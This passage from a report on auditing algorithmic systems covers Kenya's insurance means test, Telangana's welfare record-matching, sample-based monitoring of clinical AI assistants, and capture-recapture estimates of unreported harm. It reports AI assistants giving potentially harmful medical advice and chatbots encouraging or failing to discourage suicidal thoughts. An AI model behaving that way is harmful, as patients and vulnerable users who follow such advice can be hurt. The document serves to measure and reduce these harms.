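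The journalists tested those changes too. The revised version placed 47 per cent of low-income households in the correct income band, against 54 per cent for the original formula. This doesn't disprove IDinsight's estimate, because the consultants had also collected new data, while the journalists tested both versions on the 2021 survey. It isn't clear whether the authority ever adopted the changes. In November 2025 it described the original method as the one in use.

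### The authority's reply and the limits of the reconstruction

The authority did not answer the journalists' questions before they published in May 2026, but it issued a statement two days later. It said the old fund had charged some poor workers 5 per cent of their income and some rich ones 0.17 per cent, so a uniform 2.75 per cent was fairer. Nairobi Leo reported that the authority also said it groups households into bands, charges the lowest rate in each band and uses the lower end of each household's estimate. According to Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the government pays the full premiums of households that welfare records identify as destitute.

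The banding is the strongest part of this reply. The documents used for the reconstruction did not mention it, and using the lower end of an estimate would reduce overcharging. The true share of poor households that pay too much may therefore be below 80 per cent, but the authority has not published the weights or the banding rules, so nobody outside it can tell how far below.

The 92 per cent figure is much weaker evidence because it shows what households were charged, not what they should have been charged. At 2.75 per cent, a premium of 850 shillings implies an income of about 30,900 shillings a month. A household that earns 11,000 should pay about 300, so if it is charged 850 it is badly overcharged but still counted in the 92 per cent. Africa Uncensored replied that the statement did not refute its findings or properly answer its questions, according to People Daily's *Africa Uncensored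 demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026).

The reconstruction has other limits. The authority may clean the data or adjust the results in ways it did not disclose. The test used answers from trained survey staff, but people who register for insurance describe their own homes and may play down what they own to lower their premiums. The authority says it checks some answers against government databases. Because the test compared 2021 predictions with 2021 spending, it also misses the error that five years of economic change have added to 2026 premiums. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with alternatives such as a flat fee, so its results can't show that another method would treat the poor better.

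The authority has the real weights and everyone's answers, so it could settle most of this cheaply by commissioning detailed interviews about spending with a few hundred randomly chosen households and comparing their correct premiums with the ones it set. In February 2025 the deputy president said the government would adjust the tool, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry*. In July 2026 President Ruto announced plans to drop means-tested university funding, and a senator urged him to do the same for health insurance (allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026)). The authority was still using the means test in November.

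### Telangana's mistaken matches

Telangana's welfare system fails by attaching one person's records to another, whereas in Kenya the premium can be wrong even when the answers are correct. Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. In 2016 she lost the card that entitled her family to cheap rice, and in 2021 officials rejected her renewal application on the grounds that her family owned a car. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) explains that the state's system, Samagra Vedika, had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

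Samagra Vedika combines as many as 30 government databases to build a profile of each resident. The databases have no common identification number, and clerks have spelled the same name in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. According to Amnesty International, this kind of software usually starts by cleaning the records and grouping those that might match, because comparing every pair among Telangana's 380 million records would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Within each group, it scores how similar two records are, using details such as the name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and then gathers the records that seem to describe the same person.

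Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which two records count as a match. A lower threshold catches more people who hide their cars, but it also assigns cars to more people who have none. A government that bought the system to save money has a reason to set the threshold low. Amnesty International notes that Telangana's presentation to the World Bank put financial savings first and mentioned false accusations only much later.

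Errors also accumulate when a family has to pass many tests. Deccan Herald reported that the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card. If each one wrongly disqualified 0.5 per cent of entitled families, independently of the others, about 8 per cent of those families (1 − 0.995¹⁷) would fail at least one.

Officials could overrule the system, but they had to give reasons and evidence. Bee gathered the evidence herself, tracing the car's registration number to its real owner with help from a local charity. The officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake, then rejected her again because her family's income was supposedly too high. She still had no card in January 2024.

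The state says the old system of inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. It says several departments have checked samples and found very high accuracy. It also says it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and has corrected most of these errors. It has not published data to support this, and it refused to release the source code because the developer, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it.

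Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the company's general matching software with invented records, but could not afford access. The Kenyan approach would not have worked here either, because nobody outside the government had the databases. In such cases, the practical alternative is to visit the people the system rejected.

### What the recheck of ration cards found

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. A campaigner, S. Q. Masood, challenged the cancellations in court. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (Supreme Court of India, 27 April 2022), the judges noted that the state was said to have cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. They directed the state to conduct field verification of all the cards it had cancelled under instructions that the central government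 issued in 2016.

The published results cover only families that applied for a recheck. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent of those processed. About three-quarters of the cancelled cards had no application, so these figures don't support the Pulitzer Center's conclusion that at least 7.5 per cent of the cards had been wrongly rejected. The table treats every approval as a wrongful cancellation and shows how much the share of cards wrongly cancelled depends on the families that did not apply.

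| Assumption | Wrongly cancelled cards | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the approvals so far | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| 7.5% of all applicants, and nobody else | 37,000 | 1.9% |
| 7.5% of everyone | 143,000 | 7.5% |
| 7.5% of applicants and 15% of everyone else | 248,000 | 13% |

Families that knew they were not entitled had little reason to apply, which would lower the error rate among those who did not apply. But some entitled families probably never heard about the recheck, had moved away, or had given up after years of refusals, which would raise it. The application figures do not show which effect is larger.

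The approvals also can't show how often the algorithm was wrong. Some families may have become poor enough to qualify only after the state cancelled their cards. Others may have deserved approval but not received it, as Bee's experience suggests. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused the cancellations of 2014 and 2015, because the state introduced it in 2016. The recheck does show that thousands of entitled families were without cards.

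### Rechecking a random sample

A much smaller check could have answered that question. Suppose a welfare ministry refuses 50,000 applications in a year. It draws refusals by lottery from the complete list, and an independent team visits 400 of the families. The team finds that 60 were entitled to the benefit. The estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 60/400, or 15 per cent, and the 95 per cent margin of error is

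1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.035

So the true rate is probably between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent, or between 5,750 and 9,250 families. This margin of 3.5 percentage points would be almost the same for Telangana's 1.9 million cancelled cards, because it depends mainly on the number of visits. The ministry could halve the margin by visiting four times as many families.

The lottery has to include refusals whether or not anyone appealed, because the success rate of appeals depends on who appeals. The table uses illustrative figures for three ministries that each refuse 10,000 families, 1,500 of them wrongly.

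| Who appeals | Appeals from wrongly refused families | Appeals from correctly refused families | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% of wrongly refused, 6% of correctly refused | 30 | 510 | 6% |
| 5% of both | 75 | 425 | 15% |
| 20% of wrongly refused, 2% of correctly refused | 300 | 170 | 64% |

The true error rate is 15 per cent in every row. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the first ministry would look the most accurate only because its poorest applicants found it hard to appeal. A lottery gives a family that has no phone, or doesn't know what an algorithm is, the same chance of selection as everyone else.

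Visiting many families in each of a few villages would reduce travel but make the estimate less precise. If the team visited 20 families in each of 20 villages and errors had a modest correlation of 0.05 within a village, the margin of error would grow from 3.5 to about 4.9 points. Missing families matter more. Suppose the ministry had to draw 440 names to complete 400 visits. The rate among all 440 would be 14 per cent if none of the 40 missing families was entitled, and 23 per cent if all of them were. The team should therefore report how many families it could not find.

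The team should judge each family by the rules and the family's circumstances on the date of the refusal, without seeing the system's reasons, which might influence its judgment. It could also visit some approved families without knowing which they are. The team would then be less likely to assume that every family had been refused, and the visits would give a rough idea of how often the system approves people who don't qualify. For insurance premiums, the ministry should draw its sample from everyone who received an assessment, not only those who paid.

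A sample of refusals still misses people who never got as far as a decision, such as a family that gave up on the online form. Finding them requires a household survey in the same villages.

After the visits, the ministry should look up the reason for each wrongful refusal. If 40 of the 60 families lost their benefit because of a car they didn't own, the ministry should recheck every refusal that year that cited a car. The families would not have to apply, and officials could restore the benefits of those who had never complained.

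## Monitoring chatbots and clinical assistants from their records

Chatbots and clinical assistants can store every question they receive and every answer they give. A deployer can search a sample of these records for dangerous advice without waiting for a complaint, much as a ministry can recheck a sample of refusals. The records cost little to collect and show what the system advised, but the deployer may learn little from them about what happened to the patient.

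### Drawing and grading a sample

Suppose a health advice line handles 50,000 conversations a month. The deployer draws 400 at random, and local clinicians find a dangerous answer in four of them. The estimated rate is 1 per cent, or 500 conversations a month. With only four cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent.

The deployer should draw a second sample of conversations that are likely to be risky, such as those about children's doses or bleeding in pregnancy, those that broke off suddenly, and those from the week after a software update. A farm advice service could start with questions about pesticide doses. Reviewers will find more errors per hour in this sample, but the deployer has to leave it out when estimating the error rate, because risky conversations are overrepresented in it.

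Graders need to speak the user's language and know which medicines or seeds people can buy locally. They should read the whole conversation, since a mother may not mention until her third message that the baby is two weeks old. For each answer, they record whether it was wrong, how badly it could hurt someone who followed it, and whether the conversation contains enough information to tell.

Finding the cause of an error is easier if the system stores its intermediate steps. Noora Health is a non-profit whose nurses in India answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that picks out emergencies for the nurses. The software translates each message into English, uses a language model to match it to a list of symptoms, and applies fixed rules written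 by clinicians to determine whether the case is urgent. Staff can therefore see whether an error came from the translation, the symptoms, the patient's details or a missing rule. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch.

### Two reviews of one assistant

The most closely studied assistant in Africa is AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, type notes during a visit, and AI Consult comments on them. In the first version, the officer had to click a button to get advice.

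Penda's own quality team graded 100 randomly chosen cases from the early months and found no unsafe advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trained panel of outside doctors licensed in Kenya graded 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent.

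If the true rate had been 7.8 per cent in the first review too, the chance of finding no harmful advice would have been about 1 in 3,000. The cases or the software may have changed between the reviews, but the two groups of graders probably also had different standards. Even within the outside panel, one doctor raised 10 of the 37 most serious concerns. A later audit found that many of the 37 were judgement calls, mostly cases where the assistant had followed a mistake already in the officer's notes.

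Officers followed the bad advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58 per cent), but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they acted on only 22 per cent of the advice that could have reduced a risk. The records cover only the 47 per cent of consultations in which an officer clicked the button. If officers clicked mainly in difficult cases, the rate for ordinary visits could be different.

### The 2025 study and the trial that followed

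The second version of AI Consult runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", which logged its alerts without showing them.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by 106 officers, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded the notes. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the assistant during the main period, which began in March. The last column shows how well pairs of physicians agreed on whether there was an error, where 0 is the agreement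 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | Reduction according to GPT-4.1 | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 47% | 0.26 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 0.22 |

The share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57 to 49 per cent. The rates are high partly because omissions, such as a missing follow-up plan, counted as errors.

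The effect on patients was much less clear. Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit, and about 38 per cent answered. Among those who answered, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the study, about one for every 3,300 visits. Reviewers found no case in which the assistant's advice had caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Two reports concerned deaths, and the assistant had produced red alerts in both. One patient's officer was in the shadow group and could not see them. The other patient was an infant treated early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Nobody knows whether either patient would have survived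 if the officer had seen and followed the alerts, but a deployer that uses shadow mode should have a clinician watch for life-threatening alerts as they come in.

OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which focused on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants called the patients on days 3 and 14, and kept calling daily if someone didn't answer. They lost touch with only 90 patients, although 61 of those were in the AI group.

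Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. Failure meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

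Expert reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits did rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate more often when the officer had the assistant. They also judged 42 of 1,000 red-alert responses to be at least somewhat unsafe. The reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

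### Better notes without better care

An experiment with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why notes can improve more than care does (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Each worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

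The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. University doctors who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections showed none in treatment either.

The likely reason is that the model and the university doctors both saw only the notes. If a worker doesn't ask about a symptom, it won't appear in the notes, so a plan that fits the notes can still be wrong for the patient. This is a reason to discount the error reductions at Penda, where graders also saw only the notes. A clinic that monitors an assistant should have a physician re-examine a small random sample of patients to estimate how much its graders are missing.

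### Ratings and corrections from users

Penda's officers could give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 12.5 per cent of 155,450 responses, and 94.5 per cent of the ratings were positive. The officers were professionals whose managers tracked and coached their use of the tool. Patients and farmers probably rate a smaller share of responses, since a worried parent, for example, has little reason to rate an answer, but published rates are hard to find. The Nigerian workers' enthusiasm also shows that a high rating is weak evidence of good advice.

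Corrections by staff are more useful because making them is part of the job. Noora's nurses see which messages the software flagged as emergencies and can add or remove a flag, which gives a running count of missed emergencies and false alarms. The nurses work under time pressure and make mistakes too, so Jagga and colleagues treat two clinicians' labels as the standard. On 427 test messages, the first system Noora deployed caught 56.5 per cent of emergencies, and its replacement caught 81 per cent.

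This kind of check is not possible when no human reads the message. PROMPTS, a text-message service run by Jacaranda Health for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses AI to sort questions by type and urgency. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports that about 86 per cent of questions get an automated reply and the rest go to trained staff. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds the service, puts the automated share at about 70 per cent of 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. Jacaranda's director of technology told the foundation that the sorting is 90 to 93 per cent accurate.

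At that accuracy, the software missorts between 700 and 1,200 questions a day. Most of these errors are probably harmless, such as filing a question about diet under vitamins. The dangerous errors are those that send an automated reply to an urgent message, so Jacaranda would learn most from having nurses read a random sample of the questions that never reached them.

### Accuracy across languages

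Language models can now give good medical answers in some African languages. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), a Rwandan study, the best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and clearly outscored local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a similar study from Kenya, reports that scores dropped by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the Rwandan questions were in Kinyarwanda. But an average can hide a few dangerous answers, and carefully written test questions are easier than real messages.

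Real messages are short, mix languages and often use the Roman alphabet for languages that have their own script. Jagga and colleagues cite research on Indian maternal health messages in which Roman spelling lowered a triage score by up to 24 points out of 100. Their own samples were too small to establish whether accuracy differed between languages. For example, only 22 of their 769 messages were in Odia.

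Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested a maternal health chatbot on the same 150 patient profiles in three languages. The chatbot escalated every immediate emergency in English, but failed to escalate one in Hindi and three in Assamese. The numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect given how much training text is available in each language.

Comparable measurements for speech are scarce. A voice service can also make errors when its software turns the caller's words into text. If it transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the stored transcript will show a sensible answer to a question the caller didn't ask. Graders should therefore listen to the recordings for at least part of the sample.

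### What a faulty grader does to the estimate

A language model can grade all 50,000 conversations for far less than clinicians would charge, but its errors can badly distort the estimated rate. In the table, 500 of the 50,000 conversations contain dangerous answers, so the true rate is 1 per cent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Grader | Dangerous conversations flagged | Safe conversations flagged | Apparent rate |
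|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 500 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Misses 40% of dangerous ones | 300 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Also flags 0.5% of safe ones | 300 | 248 | 1.1% |
| Also flags 2% of safe ones | 300 | 990 | 2.6% |

In the third row, the rate looks almost right only because the grader's false flags nearly offset its misses. It still misses 200 dangerous conversations, and 45 per cent of its flags are wrong.

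If the deployer knows how often the grader makes each kind of error, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the last row, this gives (0.0258 − 0.02) / (0.6 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is correct. But when dangerous answers are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the deployer thought that rate was 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the formula would give 0.14 per cent, about a seventh of the true figure.

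It is safer to let the model sort the conversations and have clinicians grade some from each pile. In the last row, the model flags 1,290 conversations and passes 48,710. If clinicians read 500 of the flagged conversations and 1,500 of the others, they would find on average 116 dangerous ones in the first group and 6 in the second. Scaled up to the full piles, these counts give about 300 and 200, which add up to the true 500. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the clinicians had read 2,000 conversations at random. More importantly, they find about 120 dangerous conversations to learn from, instead of 20.

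The clinicians' grades are an imperfect standard too. Physicians at Penda agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another. Yet GPT-4.1 found a much larger improvement in treatment than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because a language model had already checked the officers' notes, so the officers may have learned to write what such models rate highly.

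Jha and colleagues used a Google model to grade answers from an OpenAI model, because a model may favour its own output. Early versions of the grader agreed with experts only 68.3 per cent of the time. One fault was that it marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, which is often appropriate in medicine.

A deployer also has to check the grader separately in each language. If 1 per cent of answers are dangerous in both English and Assamese, and the grader misses 40 per cent of them in English and 70 per cent in Assamese, it will flag 0.6 per cent of English answers and 0.3 per cent of Assamese answers, assuming no false alarms. The Assamese service would then seem twice as safe as the English one, even though both give dangerous answers at the same rate.

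### What the records leave out

A log identifies a phone or an account, which may not correspond to one person. On a shared phone, questions about three children can look like one child with a confusing illness. When a health worker reads advice aloud to a mother, the log contains the system's words but not the worker's, and the worker may have shortened the advice or changed the dose.

People who give up on an AI tool leave little or nothing in its records to review. *AI and Public Health* (2026), a report by the global health non-profit PATH, describes a pilot in Kenya in which busy clinicians never used a chatbot that they had to open by clicking an icon. A review of the chatbot's records would have found no dangerous answers. The deployer should therefore also count failed calls, unanswered messages and registered users who never come back.

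Most chatbot logs end with the answer, so they don't show whether a farmer sprayed the crop or a mother went to the clinic. Clinic records show more of what happens afterwards but can still mislead. At Penda, 7.9 per cent of patients who received a medicine that physicians judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, against 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were satisfied because they got the medicines they wanted. When a grader finds a serious error, somebody should call the user or patient within days to prevent harm and learn what happened.

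General chatbots are the largest gap in monitoring from records. If a nurse asks ChatGPT about a dose on her own phone, OpenAI holds the log and the health ministry cannot sample it. OpenAI may not know that the user is a nurse or which medicines her clinic stocks. The ministry can send the chatbot test questions in local languages and grade the answers. These tests would reveal dangerous advice, but not how many nurses had received it.

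### Privacy and consent

Health conversations may mention HIV, abortion or a violent partner, and reviewing them exposes these details to reviewers even when the patient never complained. At Penda, patients agreed to the general consent form, which covers research and follow-up calls, in 77.7 per cent of eligible visits. Korom and colleagues excluded the other visits. This respects the patients' choice, but if people with stigmatised illnesses refuse more often, graders will see too few of their cases.

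Removing names protects people but prevents the deployer from warning anyone who received dangerous advice. The deployer can give each conversation a code and have one person outside the grading team keep the list that links codes to phone numbers. That person would use the list only when a grader reports a serious error. Names can also appear in the text of a conversation or note. Penda's data team found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes, even though Penda trains its officers to leave them out, and chatbot users have had no such training.

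Privacy rules can also limit how much a deployer is able to check. Noora's agreements with Indian governments forbid it to send patient data to commercial graders, so its test set was limited to what its own clinicians had time to label. Sending conversations to a language model abroad for grading may raise the same objection. A model that runs on the deployer's own computers would avoid this, but the deployer would have to measure its accuracy from scratch.

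The service should tell users in its first message, in their own language, that staff may read conversations to check for errors. Users should be able to refuse this and still use the service. On a shared phone, the person who agreed may not be the one who writes next, so the service should repeat the notice from time to time and let anyone exclude a single conversation from routine review.

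## Estimating how much harm is missed

Suppose a ministry uses the same welfare software in two districts and receives 30 genuine complaints of wrongful refusal from each. The districts may still differ greatly in how much harm occurred, because the number of reports is the number of people exposed multiplied by the harm rate and by the probability that a harmed person reports it.

| District | Decisions | Harm rate | Families harmed | Reporting probability | Reports |
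|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| South | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

The ministry knows how many decisions it made and how many reports it received. To estimate the number of harmed families, it has to divide the reports by the reporting probability, which it doesn't know. If it used the median reporting probability from drug safety, 6 per cent, it would estimate 500 harmed families in each district, which is five times the true number in the north and half the true number in the south.

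Statisticians have found ways to estimate the reporting probability, or to do without it. Each of them relies on an assumption about who reports.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake, also works with two lists of harmed people. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

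Suppose a hotline records 120 families whose rations wrongly stopped, volunteers record 80, and 12 families are on both lists. The hotline's list contains 12 of the volunteers' 80 families, or 15 per cent. If it also contains 15 per cent of all the harmed families, the total is

120 × 80 / 12 = 800

The two lists contain only 188 different families, so 612 would be missing from both. This simple formula tends to give too high a figure when there are few matches, so analysts often use Chapman's correction:

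(120 + 1) × (80 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 753

The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 410 to 1,100, because the estimate is based on only 12 matches. With eight matches, the corrected estimate would be 1,088.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for the method. Both lists must cover the same clearly defined population, and analysts must be able to match cases reliably. The lists must be independent, and every case must be equally likely to appear on a given list. Complaints about AI will often fail to meet the last two conditions.

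### When both lists reach the same people

The table shows how the same figures (120, 80 and 12) could result from 2,000 harmed families instead of 800. Most reports come from families near the town, who have better phone signal and live closer to the volunteers.

| Where the families live | Harmed | On the hotline's list | On the volunteers' list | Expected on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near the town | 650 | 108 | 72 | 12 |
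| Remote villages | 1,350 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 12 |

The formula still gives 800, which misses 60 per cent of the harmed families. Estimating the two areas separately would give the right number near the town but not in the villages, where there are no matches and Chapman's formula gives only 116. An analyst who finds no matches in an area should send someone there instead of publishing an estimate.

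This kind of error is common. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that the two-list method often gives too low a figure in public health, because people on one list are more likely to be on the other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that severity can have the same effect, since severe cases are more likely to get onto both lists. Fieldworkers can also cause it. For *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, outreach workers in Cambodia did two counts of homeless young people, and they probably tended to go to the same familiar places both times.

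The estimate can also be too high. If volunteers don't bother to record half of the families who have already called the hotline, their list shrinks to 74 and the matches to 6. The simple formula then gives 1,480.

Two lists are least independent when one copies from the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a dataset of aviation accidents, drops a planned comparison with two other collections because the dataset already included both. No statistical adjustment can make a list independent of a dataset that contains it. A comparison between the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would have a milder form of this problem. Mengesha and colleagues think that the two draw on many of the same sources, mostly news. At best, the comparison would estimate how many incidents reached the news.

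A third list helps analysts detect and adjust for dependence between lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three lists, because testing whether two are related requires a third. But extra lists can't account for families who have no chance of appearing on any of them.

### Road deaths in Malawi

*Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* (Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues, 2012) estimated how many people died on the roads of Malawi's Lilongwe district in the year to June 2009. A hospital registry listed 97 deaths and police files listed 143, with 36 people in both. Together they recorded 204 different deaths, and the paper estimated the total at 380 (95 per cent confidence interval 298 to 463).

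The police recorded relatively more men and more crashes with several vehicles. Samuel and colleagues made separate estimates by sex, type of road user and size of crash. For each breakdown, the estimates added up to between 364 and 396.

The rules for matching records mattered far more. Many victims were dead on arrival and unidentified, and the hospital had no age for 46 of the 97. Samuel and colleagues therefore accepted a match with one detail missing if the others agreed, including the place and the time to within three hours. When they required a matching age, the estimated death rate more than doubled, to the equivalent of roughly 850 to 1,100 deaths. They preferred the lower estimate because the strict rule could never match a victim of unknown age. The lower estimate was also close to the World Health Organization's figure for Malawi, which used a completely different method.

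*Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* used the capture-recapture method to estimate the number of road victims in Bamako, Mali. The estimate was four times the number reported by health facilities and twice the number reported by the police. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied the same method to drug reactions in France and found that the voluntary reporting database held only 6.1 per cent of kidney injuries caused by medicines.

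Matching reports should be easier for AI decisions if every refusal letter carries a case number that both the hotline staff and the volunteers write down. A phone number is a poor substitute where families share phones.

### War deaths in Sudan

Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025), in *War-time mortality in Sudan*, had much worse records. They compiled three lists of people who had died since the war began in April 2023, using a public online survey, a survey passed along private networks, and obituaries on about 150 social media pages. After they removed duplicates, the lists contained 2,718 deaths in Khartoum State. They estimated that 61,202 people had died there by June 2024 (95 per cent confidence interval 22,286 to 209,151).

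Many people in Sudan share a few common names, so it was often unclear whether two records described the same person. Dahab and colleagues estimated the probability that each doubtful pair was a match and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different pairs accepted as matches. They also averaged several models of how the lists might depend on one another. They first discarded any model that estimated more than 100 unlisted deaths for every listed one, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

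The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where several of the researchers work, reported that over 90 per cent of deaths in Khartoum State had gone unrecorded (LSHTM's *'Invisible and severe' death toll of Sudan conflict revealed*). The study shows only that these deaths were missing from its three lists. Even the lower end of the interval is eight times the number of listed deaths, so the conclusion that most deaths were missing is much more certain than the estimate of 61,202 deaths. The lists probably under-represent rural and poorer people, who have less access to phones and the internet.

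Sometimes the estimate is too imprecise to use. In *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers interviewed 138 community informants in Yemen and identified 2,445 deaths, but the confidence intervals for the death rates were too wide to be informative.

### A random check as the second list

A ministry can avoid most problems with dependence between the lists by drawing one of them at random. In the earlier example of a ministry that refused 50,000 applications, an independent team visited 400 of the families and found 60 whom the ministry had wrongly refused. If three of those 60 had complained, the reporting probability would be about 5 per cent, though with so few complainants it could be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent.

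The visits already show how many families the ministry wrongly refused, so it doesn't need capture-recapture for that. It does gain an estimate of how much its complaint channel misses. The visits also include families who didn't know the refusal was a mistake, and comparing two lists of complaints could not reveal them.

### Trends instead of totals

Mengesha and colleagues try to find out whether a harm is growing faster than the use of the system. They start with a question in a fixed form: how many risk events occur in a given timeframe among a given group of subjects with a given opportunity for harm? For Kenya's insurer, the question might be "Among informal-sector households that received a premium assessment, how many did the insurer overcharge by at least half, per year?" An analyst using this wording would divide by the number of households assessed rather than by everyone registered.

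The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available for each. Direct measurements are preferred, then combinations of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. The trends in harm and exposure together determine the category.

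| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The method works well for self-driving cars in the United States, because companies have to report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. Mengesha and colleagues simulated the effect of errors in these figures and gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent.

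Mengesha and colleagues' main example is weaker. They estimate that American users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of bad conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent, and "mitigating" got a weight of 59 per cent. But they calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate, which they based on OpenAI's figures and also applied to other companies' chatbots. The improvement per conversation therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's figures, and better data on how many of these conversations people have would not test it.

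Wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match were not classified. Only a few cases were documented each year, and nobody had a full count of facial recognition searches by state and local police. Many AI harms in poorer countries would probably also go unclassified. The reconstruction of Kenya's insurance formula, for example, used a single survey from 2021, so it can't show whether overcharging is getting better or worse.

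### When a steady bias cancels

A trend is safer to interpret than a total only while the reporting probability stays constant, so that it drops out of the comparison:

reports in year 2 / reports in year 1 = (harms in year 2 × probability in year 2) / (harms in year 1 × probability in year 1)

Mengesha and colleagues add that the way of measuring must also stay the same.

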